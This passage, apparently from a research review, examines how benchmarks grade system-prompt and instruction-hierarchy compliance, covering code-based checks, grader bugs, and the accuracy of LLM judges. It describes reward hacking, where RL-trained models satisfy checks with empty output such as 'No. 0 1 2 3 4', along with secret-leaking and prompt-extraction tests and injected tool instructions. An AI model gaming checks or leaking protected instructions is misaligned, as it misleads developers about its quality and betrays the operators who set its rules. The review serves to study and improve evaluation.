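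In *IHEval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) split the *IFEval* prompts in a similar way and then wrote user messages with incompatible formatting rules. Their benchmark has 3,538 examples in nine tasks, and code grades all of them. In one task, the system message tells the model to extract the verbs from a text, while the user asks for a Spanish translation. The code compares the response with a reference list of verbs, so any translated text lowers the model's score.

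Models that obey the system message often explain themselves first, such as by apologizing that they can only extract verbs. Strict scoring can penalize this explanation, while loose scoring deletes it if it fits on one line. Zhang and colleagues average the two scores on tasks where they compute both, so a response to a pass-or-fail constraint earns half credit if it passes only the loose check. A model that always obeys but always adds a preface that fails the strict check would score 50%, the same as a model that obeys perfectly half the time and ignores the system prompt otherwise. GPT-4o's score on single-turn formatting rules fell from 85.6% to 49.5% when the user's instructions conflicted with them. Prefaces probably explain only a small part of this drop, because a response can include an extra sentence and still satisfy many formatting rules, but we can't tell how much from the average.

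*RuLES*, an earlier benchmark from some of the same researchers as *System-IFEval*, checks required and prohibited phrases differently. *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (Mu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a set of 14 scenarios based on computer security and children's games. A function of a few lines grades each scenario, and it doesn't have to track the conversation because the correct behavior depends only on the latest user message. For a required phrase, the code ignores punctuation and spacing and accepts "thank you." in place of "Thank you!". For a prohibited phrase, it looks for an exact match, so if the secret password is "Open Sesame", a model that reveals "open sesame" passes.

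Both choices reduce false fails, but the second misses some real leaks, because anyone who reads "open sesame" has effectively learned the password. A model could also leak it backwards or with spaces between the letters. Some of the benchmark's harder test messages disguise the request for a violation, which makes altered leaks more likely. The researchers also cut off each response at 100 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or less), so the check misses any later leak, though they consider 100 tokens typically enough. Nearly all of these errors make models look better at keeping secrets than they are.

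Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) evaluated newly trained models on *IHEval*, *RuLES* and *IH-Benchmark*, among others, in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*. They divided each model's score under conflict by its score on the same task without conflict. This ratio is unaffected by wrongly failed responses if the error rate is the same in both conditions. For example, if code wrongly fails 10% of compliant responses and makes no other mistakes, true rates of 60% and 90% become 54% and 81%, and the ratio stays at 0.67. But under conflict, models more often quote banned words and explain themselves, which can make code fail compliant responses. If code wrongly failed 20% of compliant responses with conflict and 5% without, the scores would be 48% and 85.5%, and the ratio would fall to 0.56.

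Chen and colleagues avoid the difficulties of matching by choosing training tasks with exactly one right answer. In one example, the system message says to put the user's message inside text tags, and the user asks the model to swap uppercase and lowercase letters in the system message. A Python function produces the exact correct response from the user's message. This removes nearly all ambiguity, but few real system prompts contain only instructions that a Python function could carry out.

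### Bugs and how to find them

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed *IFEval* by hand and drew on reports from its users. They found a small number of faulty test cases and sorted them into four groups.

| Fault | Example | Result for a model that tries to obey |
|---|---|---|
| The code can't perform the test | The prompt asks for "#" at least four times, but the code counts only the letters a to z | No valid verdict |
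| The code contradicts the prompt | The prompt asks for the letter "o" at least six times, but the code requires fewer than six | Obeying the prompt means failing |
| The prompt has a typo | It asks for exactly six asterisks and shows seven | Copying the example can mean failing |
| The prompt is impossible | It asks the model to repeat a sentence that contains commas and to use no commas | No response can comply |

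An impossible prompt lowers every model's score equally. A contradictory check is worse, because it gives a higher score to a model that disobeys. A few such cases hardly mattered when models failed a quarter of the prompts, but they matter now that models fail far fewer. In tests by Dong and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 95.9%, failing about 22 of 541 prompts. Five faulty prompts would raise that number by nearly a quarter. *System-IFEval* and *IHEval* took their prompts from *IFEval*, so they may have some of the same faults.

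People can find bugs in the checking code by labeling responses without seeing the code's results. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), a benchmark with up to 20 instructions in a prompt, describes such an audit. It exposed a check that wrongly treated the line opening a code block as a short title. After the researchers fixed this, 18 of the 19 audited checks matched every human label. The exception was a check for at least two named sources, which wrongly failed three of 15 responses. Each of the other checks had only 15 to 31 labels, too few to say much about its individual reliability. Together, though, those 18 checks had at least 270 labels and no errors, which suggests an average error rate of about 1% or less. The check for named sources was probably the weakest because recognizing a source, unlike counting lines, takes some understanding of the text.

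OpenAI researchers tested each grader before including it in *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a dataset that trains models to obey higher-priority instructions when a user or tool message conflicts with them. Each task has its own Python grader. A language model writes the task, the grader, a few responses that should pass and a few that should fail. The researchers then run automatic checks on the code, remove irrelevant differences in how responses present JSON, and keep only tasks whose grader judges the examples correctly. They say this eliminates almost all mismatches between instructions and code but doesn't guarantee that a grader is correct, so they also review the tasks manually.

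For the kettle shop, the examples that should pass might include response A and a reply about the Cheapside branch, and the ones that should fail might include "CHEAP!" and a reply with "cheap" in bold. These would catch a failure to convert the text to lowercase, but not the problem with "cheapest" unless someone had thought to include an example of it. When one language model writes both the grader and the examples, it can put the same misreading into both, and the grader will then pass the test despite the error.

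During training, another language model writes messages to attack the model, and Guo and colleagues also have to protect their graders from these messages. The graders depend only on the higher-priority instructions, so nothing in a user's message can change what counts as a pass. The researchers leave out tasks that Python can't grade objectively.

Automatic testing can cover more cases than a programmer would think of. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) applies fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs to expose its faults. One target was a check on tool calls, the structured requests that a model sends to other software. A version that only checked for the required fields accepted 87% of 500 incorrect calls, including some with the wrong tool name or the wrong values. A stricter version accepted none. All 500 calls were generated errors, so the test doesn't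 measure how often either version would accept real models' mistakes, or whether the stricter one rejects correct calls.

### Checking actions as well as words

A program that searches the log of a model's tool calls can check instructions that leave no trace in the reply, such as consulting the stock list before quoting a price. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley and colleagues designed a small language for such tests. Its true-or-false statements, called predicates, can match text, confirm that output is valid JSON or code, identify the language of a response, or inspect tool calls. Logical operators combine predicates, so the shop's test could require that the reply doesn't contain "cheap" and that the log contains a call to the stock list. An LLM judge can also serve as a predicate, but most of the benchmark's scenarios don't use one.

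Adding a condition to a check can change what its score measures. McCauley and colleagues wrote some system prompts at three levels of strictness. The first states the rule, the second also tells the model to ignore attempts to override it, and the third adds a scripted refusal. At the third level, a model passes only if it obeys the original rule and also gives the scripted refusal. Average compliance across 32 model configurations rose from 78.3% at the first level to 93.2% at the second, then fell to 85.0% at the third. DeepSeek V3.1 dropped from 88.6% at the second level to 41.1% at the third. As McCauley and colleagues point out, the average decline doesn't establish that models broke the original rule more often. For example, a model told not to write a certain word would fail if it avoided the word but refused in its own words. Separate pass rates for the two conditions would show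 how often models broke the original rule.

Another check compares the final state of a database with the state that a correct agent would leave. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit that tested the official graders of several agent benchmarks with deliberately flawed solutions. In one of these benchmarks, τ²-bench, agents serve simulated customers. The checks were too weak in 57 of its 146 tasks. In 33 of these, they rejected an agent that did nothing but accepted one that did almost the right thing. In the other 24, an agent that did nothing passed the database comparison. This can happen when the correct outcome is to change nothing. For example, if a shop's rules forbid a refund, the database looks the same whether the agent refused it properly or never answered. Across the benchmarks, the graders were sometimes too strict but more often too lenient. The audit's figures count tasks in which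 a wrong solution could pass, but models may rarely produce those solutions.

Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, asked people to check a code-based scorer directly. The scorer compares a model's tool calls with a reference list on four measures: whether the model chose the right tools, supplied the right arguments, followed the right order and covered every part of the request. If the reference contains $m$ calls $e_1,\dots,e_m$ and the model made calls $g_1,g_2,\dots$, the score for order is

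$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[g_i = e_i],$$

the share of positions with the expected tool. (If the model makes too few calls, the missing positions count as wrong.) In one example, the first two calls are independent calculations and the third combines their results. A model that swapped the first two scored only 1/3, although their order makes no difference to the result.

The auditors reviewed 120 difficult records, 20 from each of six types of workflow, and judged all four scores for each. They agreed with the code on 445 of 480 verdicts, or 92.7%. Agreement was 98.3% for coverage and 97.5% for order but only 82.5% for arguments. Among the workflow types, agreement was lowest (85.0%) for those with optional steps. In about 16 of the 21 disagreements over arguments, the code had deducted points because the model added an argument that the tool's specification allowed but the reference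 didn't contain. Several disagreements over tool choice involved two tools with different names that did equivalent jobs.

The audit's 92.7% figure is hard to generalize. The auditors saw the code's scores before deciding whether they agreed, which probably raised agreement. But Verma and colleagues deliberately included many records with imperfect scores, where the code was more likely to be wrong. Only one person judged each record, so some of the disagreements may be that person's mistakes.

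The deductions for extra arguments had little effect overall. Extra arguments were the only fault in 0.83% of the benchmark's 186,654 tool calls, and giving all of those calls full credit would raise the average argument score from 90.5% to 91.0%. Auditing difficult cases is a good way to discover how a check fails, but researchers need the full data to measure how much the failure changes the score.

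### Passing the check without answering

Guo and colleagues chose code-based checks for training partly because models learn to exploit LLM judges, but models can exploit code-based checks too. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, using *IFBench*, which extends *IFEval* to more kinds of constraint. They measured constraint satisfaction with IFBench's loose scoring and had LLM judges rate from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the underlying request.

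In one test, a request included the constraint that the response contain exactly five numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and received full credit from the code. The judges gave this response 2.00 for quality, compared with 9.33 for the same model's response without the constraint. Among the leading models that Yoon and colleagues tested, those with higher constraint scores tended to have lower quality scores.

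They then trained five model configurations, with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning that rewarded responses for passing the checks. The training data contained 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. Average constraint satisfaction rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell by an average of 2.05 points on prompts that a model failed before training and passed afterward. It also fell by 1.26 points on prompts that the model passed both times, so the decline wasn't limited to prompts where compliance had improved.

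The smallest model's responses shrank from 485 tokens to 152 on average. LLM judges may favor longer answers, which could account for some of the measured loss of quality. But a preference for length can't explain the response with five numbers, or the results on three other benchmarks, whose graders use rubrics that also cover content. On those benchmarks, the trained models beat their original versions in only 14 of 45 comparisons.

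To fix this, the researchers calculated how probable the model found each response given the request without the constraints. They gave a bonus to responses that passed a check and whose probability fell within a range set by the original model's answers. Suspiciously predictable text, such as repeated phrases, got no reward. Constraint satisfaction then rose only to 34.6%, but quality stayed at 4.59. Much of the larger gain under ordinary training therefore seems to have come from responses that did little except satisfy the check.

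For "No. 0 1 2 3 4," the pass is correct in the narrow sense, because the response does contain exactly five numbers. But it is a mistake to read the score as a measure of how well a model follows instructions in general. Yoon and colleagues note that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, assesses instruction following with *IFBench*'s constraint scores alone. If the kettle shop trained its assistant to pass the short program above, the assistant could learn to answer every question with "Aldo, £18," which would pass, as would refusing every question.

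Some benchmarks add a minimum standard. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centered models, describes a test with strict and loose scoring in which a response gets zero if it is incoherent, highly repetitive or in the wrong language, however many explicit constraints it satisfies. This rule would give zero to a response that fills its word count with repeated phrases, but probably not to "Aldo, £18.", which is coherent.

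### Rules that code can't check

Where code can check an instruction, it isn't biased toward long or polished answers, and anyone can rerun it years later on the same responses. Zhang and colleagues cite low cost and reproducibility as reasons to prefer it to the GPT-based grading in *SysBench*. Its errors are also easier to fix than a judge's, since a programmer can find the faulty line, correct it and regrade the stored responses, as *Instruction Stacking Collapse* did.

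Many instructions in real system prompts are hard to turn into code. Mu and colleagues collected prompts from public assistants and concluded that the rules in them bear little resemblance to the simple, verifiable instructions in existing benchmarks. One prompt casts the model as Carlos, a duck in Baltimore's harbor. It forbids human language but also calls for descriptions of what Carlos does, and its sample reply describes him in English. A program that detected English would reject that reply. Carlos also has a secret that he may reveal only to a user who says an exact phrase. Code can easily detect the phrase, but it can't reliably determine whether a reply hints at the secret.

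Testers can make some conditional rules checkable by controlling the conversation. Mu and colleagues took the system prompt of a real adventure game and added up to 20 rules of the form "if this happens, output that text". They wrote the user messages that trigger each rule in advance, so the code never had to decide whether a rule applied. This works well for counting how many rules a model can handle at once. It doesn't help with the shop's returns-address rule, because testers can't fix in advance how real customers will word their complaints.

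Leaving out the rules that code can't check can change which model looks better. In McCauley and colleagues' tests of conflicts between a user and a system prompt, GPT 5.2 obeyed 96.3% of rules about format, wording and language, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite obeyed 85.4%. On rules about permitted topics and opinions, where grading depends more on LLM judges, Nova 2 Lite scored 97.9% and GPT 5.2 scored 89.7%. Judge errors could account for part of that gap, but the judges made none in the validation sample, so the two models probably have different strengths. A developer who looked only at the format scores would choose GPT 5.2, even for a product whose main rule is to stay on topic.

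The kettle shop's program has the same problem on a small scale. It would give full marks to an assistant that wrote, "Try the supermarket. You look like you need the discount."

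## How LLM judges are set up and how often they are right

Almost any LLM judge would mark the reply that insults the shop's customer and sends them to the supermarket as a failure, because a language model can assess meaning as well as wording. Benchmarks therefore leave most rules about topic, role and tone to judges. But a judge can overlook a rule or apply it too strictly, and how often this happens depends on the judge's prompt and the responses it grades. Published accuracy figures for judges of system-prompt adherence range from chance level to 100%.

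### What goes into a judge call

A judge call is one request to a language model. To check the shop's topic rule, the request would contain the system prompt, the customer's message, the assistant's reply and a rubric item such as "Does the reply discuss only products that the shop sells?" Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, write the task as

$$j = J(x, y, r),$$

where $x$ is everything the model was given (the system prompt and the conversation so far), $y$ is its response and $r$ is the rubric item. The verdict $j$ is 1 if the response satisfies the item and 0 if it doesn't.

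A program collects the verdicts, so researchers ask for them in a fixed format. The judge prompt of Mu and colleagues asks for a JSON object with two fields. For response B, which called the kettle cheap and said the supermarket's leaks, the output might be:

```json
{
  "reasoning": "The reply uses a banned word and discusses a rival's kettle.",
  "follows_system_instructions": false
}
```

The judge's reasoning can change its verdict only if the reasoning field comes first, because a language model produces text from left to right and would otherwise be justifying a verdict it had already written.

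The judge needs the system prompt because a bad reply can look fine without it. In one *RealGuardrails* test case, the system prompt sets up an assistant that writes cold emails to sales prospects. The assistant must remind users to describe what they are selling if they haven't, and must not engage with other topics. The user can't work out how to cancel an Apple TV subscription and asks for a cold email to Tim Cook. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, wrote a competent email. GPT-4o explained that it only helps with sales emails and asked for details of a product. A judge that saw only the two replies would have no reason to fail Llama's email, and might prefer it.

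The judge often needs the earlier conversation too. In 356 of the 500 conversations in *SysBench*, the user's messages build on previous ones, and Qin and colleagues give their judge the full history. But a judge that sees the history could fail the assistant's third, fourth and fifth replies for a mistake in the second. Mu and colleagues address this by telling their judge to grade only the latest response and to disregard whether earlier ones followed the instructions.

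The same prompt also tells the judge to "give leniency to exact wording and style." This probably prevents many false fails. If a system prompt tells an assistant to explain its purpose when a user goes off topic, any clear explanation should count. But some of the benchmark's system prompts require exact wording. One requires a proofreading assistant to end every message with a set sentence recommending a browser extension. Another says that when users try to extract the instructions, the reply must start with a particular phrase and must not apologize. In both cases, a lenient judge could pass a paraphrase that code checking for the exact words would fail. The score therefore depends partly on how strict the researchers tell the judge to be.

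### Who decides which rules apply

Judge set-ups differ mainly in how much of the interpretation people do in advance. For the checklists in *SysBench*, annotators decide which constraints apply to each user message before the judge sees anything. When the user's request conflicts with the system prompt, the checklist also reflects the correct behavior. Qin and colleagues argue that this makes the judge's job straightforward.

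In *RealGuardrails*, by contrast, the judge gets the same list of rules for every conversation that uses a given system prompt. For the kettle shop's rule about giving the returns address to customers who complain, a *SysBench* annotator would put the address on the checklist only for messages that are complaints. A *RealGuardrails* judge would get the rule every time and have to decide for itself whether "It's a bit loud" is a complaint.

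The second method takes much less work. Mu and colleagues needed 14 lists of rules for 743 test cases, while Qin and colleagues needed a checklist for each of 2,500 messages. The second method also works for conversations that nobody planned. A shop can grade last week's customer chats by giving a judge its list of rules, but it couldn't have written checklists for those messages before customers sent them.

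*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses rubric items written for each conversation. Experts wrote the items, and a language model trained specifically for the task checks responses against them. Pan and colleagues count 4,972 items for its 507 conversations with system prompts, nearly ten each, compared with about 2.5 for each message they took from *SysBench*. More items can mean narrower questions, which are usually easier to answer, but they also give the judge more chances to make a mistake.

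McCauley and colleagues avoid much of the problem by designing each test around one constraint, so the judge doesn't have to find the relevant rule in a long prompt.

| Benchmark | What the judge is given | Who decides which rules apply | What the judge returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SysBench* | A checklist for each user message | Annotators | A verdict on each item |
| *RealGuardrails* | A list of rules for each system prompt | The judge | One verdict on the whole response |
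| *IH-Benchmark* | A four-level scale for each kind of rule | The test's designers | A level, which code converts to pass or fail |
| *AdvancedIF* | Expert rubric items for each conversation | Experts | A verdict on each item |

A single verdict on the whole response is enough to calculate the share of responses that break no rules. It doesn't show how many rules a response broke, or which ones, unless the judge mentions them in its reasoning. If a model fails half its tests because of one badly worded rule, the developer has to read the judge's reasoning to find out.

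### Where the line falls between pass and fail

*IH-Benchmark* shows how much a score can depend on whether partial compliance counts as a pass. When the system prompt forbids a topic and the user asks about it, the judge labels the response "refused", "did not fulfill", "partially fulfilled" or "fully fulfilled". The first two count as passes. Across all 32 model configurations, 5.4% of these responses partially fulfilled the forbidden request and 3.7% fully fulfilled it, so the judge failed 9.0%. If McCauley and colleagues had counted partial fulfillment as a pass, the failure rate would have been 3.7% with the same labels from the judge.

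The line matters much less in tests where a tool's output contains an instruction that the model should ignore, because few responses adopted the instruction only partially. In these tests, 32.4% of responses adopted it fully and 5.0% partially.

The team grades control cases more generously. A response passes if it either "fully completed" or "substantially completed" a legitimate task. The judge put 60.8% of responses in the first category and 36.6% in the second, so requiring full completion would have cut the pass rate from 97% to 61%. The generous rule seems right here, because these controls exist to catch useless models, and a mostly complete answer isn't useless. But a reader who saw only the 97% might think that nearly every answer was complete.

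A judge that only answers yes or no also relies on such lines, but they are inside the model, where nobody can see them or move them afterward. McCauley and colleagues use four levels, so they can publish the distribution of ratings, and anyone who disagrees with where they drew the line can recalculate the result.

Their code also limits what the judge has to decide by not sending it responses that have already failed another check. This happened in 5.2% of the conflict cases about reporting information faithfully.

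### RubricEval's test of 18 judges

Most validation studies test one judge on one benchmark's own material, so their results are hard to compare. *RUBRICEVAL*, published in March 2026, tests 18 judges on rubric items from six benchmarks. Each of its 3,486 items consists of an instruction, a response and one yes-or-no question. Of these items, 1,468 involve a system prompt (377 from *SysBench* and 1,091 from *AdvancedIF*). Nine open models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters generated the responses, and Pan and colleagues did not edit them, so the violations are mistakes that models actually made.

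The items are much harder than average because the researchers kept only disputed ones. They started with 20,685 items and had four LLM judges grade all of them, one full checklist at a time. They threw out every item the four agreed on. The same judges then graded each remaining item separately. If all four now agreed, the item went into the "easy" set with their shared verdict as its label. If they still disagreed, two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the judges' arguments, and the item went into the "hard" set if those two reached the same verdict.

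The table gives balanced accuracy on the system-prompt items for nine of the judges. Guessing would score 50%. Pan and colleagues ran only some of the judges on both sets.

| Judge | Easy items | Hard items | Role in building the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 49.5% | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not tested | 52.1% | One of the four judges |
| GPT-4.1 | Not tested | 60.1% | One of the four judges |
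| GPT-5.1 | Not tested | 70.0% | Sorted items by kind of rule |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Not tested | 73.2% | Helped set the hard labels |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Not tested | 74.9% | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not tested | 78.9% | None |
| gpt-oss-120b | 90.8% | 79.4% | None |
| o3 | Not tested | 82.4% | Helped set the hard labels |

GPT-4o, the judge in both *SysBench* and *RealGuardrails*, did no better than chance at matching the labels on the hard items. A judge's errors shrink the difference between two models by a factor called Youden's J, which was about zero for GPT-4o and 0.65 for o3. With 595 hard system-prompt items, the margin of error is roughly four percentage points for percentage scores near 50% and roughly three for o3's. The gap between GPT-4o and Claude could easily be chance, as could the gap between gpt-oss-120b (an OpenAI model with downloadable weights) and o3, but the gap between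 those two pairs could not.

Small models did poorly even on the easy items, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scoring 67% and 66% on the system-prompt questions. Some researchers use judges of about this size to provide rewards when training other models, because larger judges are expensive to run millions of times. A judge at 67% has a Youden's J of about a third, so most of the difference between a model that obeys and one that doesn't would disappear from the reward.

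### What the low scores mean

Pan and colleagues' hard set contains only items on which their four original judges split. At least one and at most three of the judges therefore agreed with the eventual label on each item, so their average accuracy in that round had to be between 25% and 75%, however good they were. This partly explains the low scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1, which were two of the four. If the researchers had started with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro instead, the hard items would have been different, and those two models would probably have scored lower.

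GPT-4o wasn't one of the four, so its score is better evidence of a real weakness. It may make some of the same mistakes as GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, but that is unlikely to explain why it did no better than guessing when Gemini 3 Pro scored 79% on the same items.

The score for o3, by contrast, may be too high, because a hard item has a label only if o3 agreed with it. Its 82.4% partly measures how often it repeats its own verdict once it can no longer see the other judges' arguments. Two results suggest this advantage was modest. DeepSeek-R1 had the same role and scored only 73.2%. And o3 was the best single judge, with 79.9% accuracy, on a separate set of disputed items that people had labeled, where it had no such advantage.

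The labels are also imperfect. Two human annotators checked a random sample of 160 items from both sets, and their verdicts matched the labels on 85.0%. A judge that always agreed with these two people would score about 85% on such a sample, which makes Gemini 3 Pro's 79% on the hard items look much better. *RUBRICEVAL* may also have little room left to measure improvement, because a judge more accurate than o3 and DeepSeek-R1 would lose points wherever it corrected them.

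So the hard set is good evidence that judges differ greatly on difficult items and that GPT-4o is a poor choice for judging them. It is weak evidence of any judge's exact accuracy, and it is least reliable for ranking the models that helped build it.

### One item at a time, with written reasons

Pan and colleagues also tested whether the set-up of the call affects accuracy. They gave two judges, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and GPT-4.1, a sample of easy and hard items in four ways. The judge either received the whole checklist at once or one item per call, and either gave its verdict immediately or wrote out its reasoning first. These are the balanced accuracies:

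| Set-up | Qwen, all items | GPT-4.1, all items | Qwen, system prompts | GPT-4.1, system prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist, verdicts only | 61.0% | 63.4% | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Whole checklist, reasoning first | 69.9% | 70.4% | 74.9% | 79.7% |
| One item, verdict only | 69.0% | 75.5% | 69.6% | 78.9% |
| One item, reasoning first | 77.4% | 82.2% | 75.3% | 81.5% |

Across all items, each change helped both judges. Written reasoning added between 6.7 and 9.0 percentage points. When the judges reasoned in writing, asking about one item at a time added another 7.5 points for Qwen and 11.7 for GPT-4.1. Pan and colleagues suggest that a judge with a long checklist can miss individual items, and that written reasoning makes it find evidence in the response. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test them.

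The benefit of separate calls is less clear for system prompts. Once the judges wrote out their reasoning, separate calls added only 0.4 points for Qwen and 1.8 for GPT-4.1. On the hard system-prompt items alone, judging the whole checklist in one call did better, by 6.1 points for Qwen and 4.2 for GPT-4.1.

The way the items were selected also distorts this comparison. The benchmark includes only items on which judges disagreed when they graded whole checklists, which makes that method look worse than it would on a normal sample. The easy items are those on which the four judges agreed when using separate calls with reasons, so these items favor separate calls. The judges still disagreed on the hard items, which may be why the advantage of separate calls vanished or reversed there. GPT-4.1's results are especially hard to interpret because it was one of the four judges, so the label of every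 easy item is the verdict it gave when asked about that item separately. Its 95.7% accuracy on the easy items in that set-up mostly shows that it is consistent.

Qwen did not help produce the labels, so its 7.5-point gain is more trustworthy. But that gain applies only to disputed items, which make up about a sixth of the original collection. If separate calls made no difference on the other items, they would raise a judge's accuracy on a whole benchmark by a little over one point.

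Grading each checklist item in a separate call also costs much more. Grading one model on all of *SysBench* takes 2,500 calls with whole checklists and 5,962 with one item per call. For *AdvancedIF*, it takes 1,645 and 12,442. Written reasoning makes each call longer but adds no calls, and on system prompts it improved both judges by about 11 points when they graded whole checklists. A team with a limited budget should therefore ask for reasoning first and save separate calls for items that the judge seems to get wrong.

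Pan and colleagues add that separate calls and reasoning also bring different judges' scores closer together, though a sizable gap remains.

### Rules that judges find difficult

Pan and colleagues sorted the items into 13 kinds of rule and found that most judges did poorly on five: topic scope, format and structure, role and persona, general quality requirements, and task completion. The next table shows the first three and two others for comparison. The figures are plain accuracy and cover all instructions, including those without a system prompt.

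| Kind of rule | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic scope | 72.9% | 83.5% | 72.9% | 78.4% |
| Role and persona | 71.1% | 81.6% | 72.0% | 77.6% |
| Format and structure | 75.9% | 86.1% | 66.8% | 84.9% |
| Order of elements | 80.0% | 94.7% | 61.3% | 89.3% |
| Style and tone | 79.4% | 87.0% | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| All kinds | 77.5% | 86.2% | 71.2% | 81.4% |

The evidence that judges are less accurate is strongest for persona and topic rules, where three of the four judges scored about three to six points below their own averages. One persona item asks whether the model wrote like "a painfully shy 11 year old girl," and two sensible readers could disagree about what counts as painfully shy. Topic rules are vague in the same way. The kettle shop's assistant could mention tea, descaling fluid or the price of electricity, and a judge would have to decide each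 time whether it had strayed from the shop's products. These lower scores are a problem for anyone testing system prompts, because roles and permitted topics are among the most common things developers put in them.

The evidence that judges struggle with format is weaker. Pan and colleagues call format consistently difficult, but they compare each judge's score with its average on related rules, such as limits on quantity. Compared with their averages on all rules, o3-mini did better on format, gpt-oss-120b did about the same, and only GPT-4o did much worse. GPT-4o was also bad at checking the order of elements, which gpt-oss-120b judged correctly almost 95% of the time. These look more like weaknesses of GPT-4o than of judges in general.

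Pan and colleagues suggest checking format rules with code instead of an LLM judge. Code can check for valid JSON or a numbered list, but no simple program can check whether a text is "formatted as a travelogue video script," which is one of their format items. Some format rules will therefore still need an LLM judge.

Tone was easier to judge than one might expect, and three of the four judges did better on it than usual. This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that a judge's verdicts on flattery often contradicted people's. But the labels here come from language models, which may apply similar standards for a friendly or formal tone, so agreement between models doesn't prove that the shop's customers would find a reply courteous.

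These figures all come from disputed items, so they don't show how often judges fail on an ordinary persona or topic rule. They also depend on which responses were disputed. If the four judges nearly always agreed on a kind of rule, the figures would include only its most awkward cases, and it could look harder to judge than it is.

### Why high validation figures and near-chance results can both be true

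GPT-4o agreed with people more than 94% of the time in *SysBench*'s own validation but did no better than guessing on *RUBRICEVAL*'s hard system-prompt items, some of which come from *SysBench*. Both results can be true because hard items are rare. *RUBRICEVAL* started with 2,478 rubric items from *SysBench*, of which 217 (8.8%) went into the hard set and 160 (6.5%) into the easy set. The other 85% either got the same verdict from all four judges at the start or were removed later because they lacked a reliable label.

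Suppose GPT-4o is right about 99% of that remaining 85%, and performs on the rest as it did on the system-prompt items in general. Its overall accuracy would then be about

$$0.848 \times 0.99 + 0.065 \times 0.84 + 0.088 \times 0.50 \approx 0.94.$$

This estimate is rough because it treats balanced accuracy as plain accuracy and assumes the 99% figure. In a human-labeled sample of tricky items, unanimous verdicts from the four judges were right 96.6% of the time. Using that figure instead of 99% gives a total of 92%. With either figure, a judge that does no better than chance on the hard items can still score above 90% in validation.

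McCauley and colleagues found no errors in 300 verdicts by GPT 5.6 Terra, although they deliberately included many borderline responses. But their judge answers one question about one rule, usually after a single user message, and uses a detailed scale written for that kind of rule. The system-prompt items that *RUBRICEVAL* takes from *AdvancedIF* come from conversations with nearly ten rubric items each. GPT 5.6 Terra is also a 2026 model, while *RUBRICEVAL*'s newest judges date from late 2025. The perfect result could come from the better model, the narrower questions or both. Only testing the same judge on both sets of items could separate these explanations.

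Newer judges seem to be better. On the hard system-prompt items, OpenAI's general-purpose models improved from 49.5% for GPT-4o to 60.1% for GPT-4.1 and 70.0% for GPT-5.1, although the way the items were selected lowered GPT-4.1's score. A benchmark that still uses GPT-4o as its judge could probably improve its verdicts by switching to a newer model, but its new scores would not be comparable with the old ones.

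How violations are produced also affects how hard they are to spot. *SEQUOR* includes a test of judges on responses written deliberately to satisfy or violate a constraint. Pan and colleagues created half of the 506 items in their human-labeled set in a similar way. They asked GPT-4.1 to make the smallest edit that would turn a compliant response into a violation, or the reverse, and annotators checked each edit. This produces equal numbers of compliant responses and violations, and researchers know in advance what each label should be. But deliberate violations are usually clear, while a model that tries to comply and fails may break the rule much less obviously, for example by slipping out of a persona for half a sentence. Pan and colleagues used unedited responses in their main benchmark for this reason.

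Even so, their responses came from fairly small models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Stronger models break fewer rules, and the violations that remain are probably subtler, so judges may do worse on them. *RUBRICEVAL* also leaves out agents, which can take dozens of steps before answering. *SWE-Misbehavior* found that judges struggle to assess instruction following across long agent logs. Such a log can contain a single forbidden tool call among hundreds of permitted ones, and a judge that reads the whole log at once could miss it for the same reason it misses an item on a long checklist.

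A rough estimate of how well a model follows its system prompt depends mostly on the judge's accuracy on ordinary items, and 94% accuracy may be good enough. Choosing between two strong models requires accuracy on the hard items, because both models will pass most of the ordinary ones. Suppose 9% of verdicts are as difficult as *RUBRICEVAL*'s hard items, and two models differ only on those, one satisfying 80% of the constraints and the other 40%. The true gap between their scores is then 3.6 percentage points. Grading with a judge as accurate as o3 would show a gap of about 2.3 points, and grading with GPT-4o would show almost none.

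## Whether an LLM judge gives the same verdict twice

If an LLM judge passes a reply once and fails the identical reply another time, one of the verdicts is wrong. Researchers can spot this without gold labels, so they can easily test a judge's consistency on any material. Consistent verdicts don't prove that the judge is accurate, because it can make the same mistake twice.

Researchers test consistency in three ways. They can rerun the same request. They can reword the judge's prompt while asking for the same decision, for example by replacing "Does the reply discuss only products that the shop sells?" with "Does the reply stick to the shop's own products?" Or they can reword the response without changing whether it complies, for example by replacing "gladly" with "happily" in the kettle shop's response A. A consistent judge would give the same verdict each time.

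### Sending the same request again

A language model normally chooses each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the model should always choose the most probable token. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

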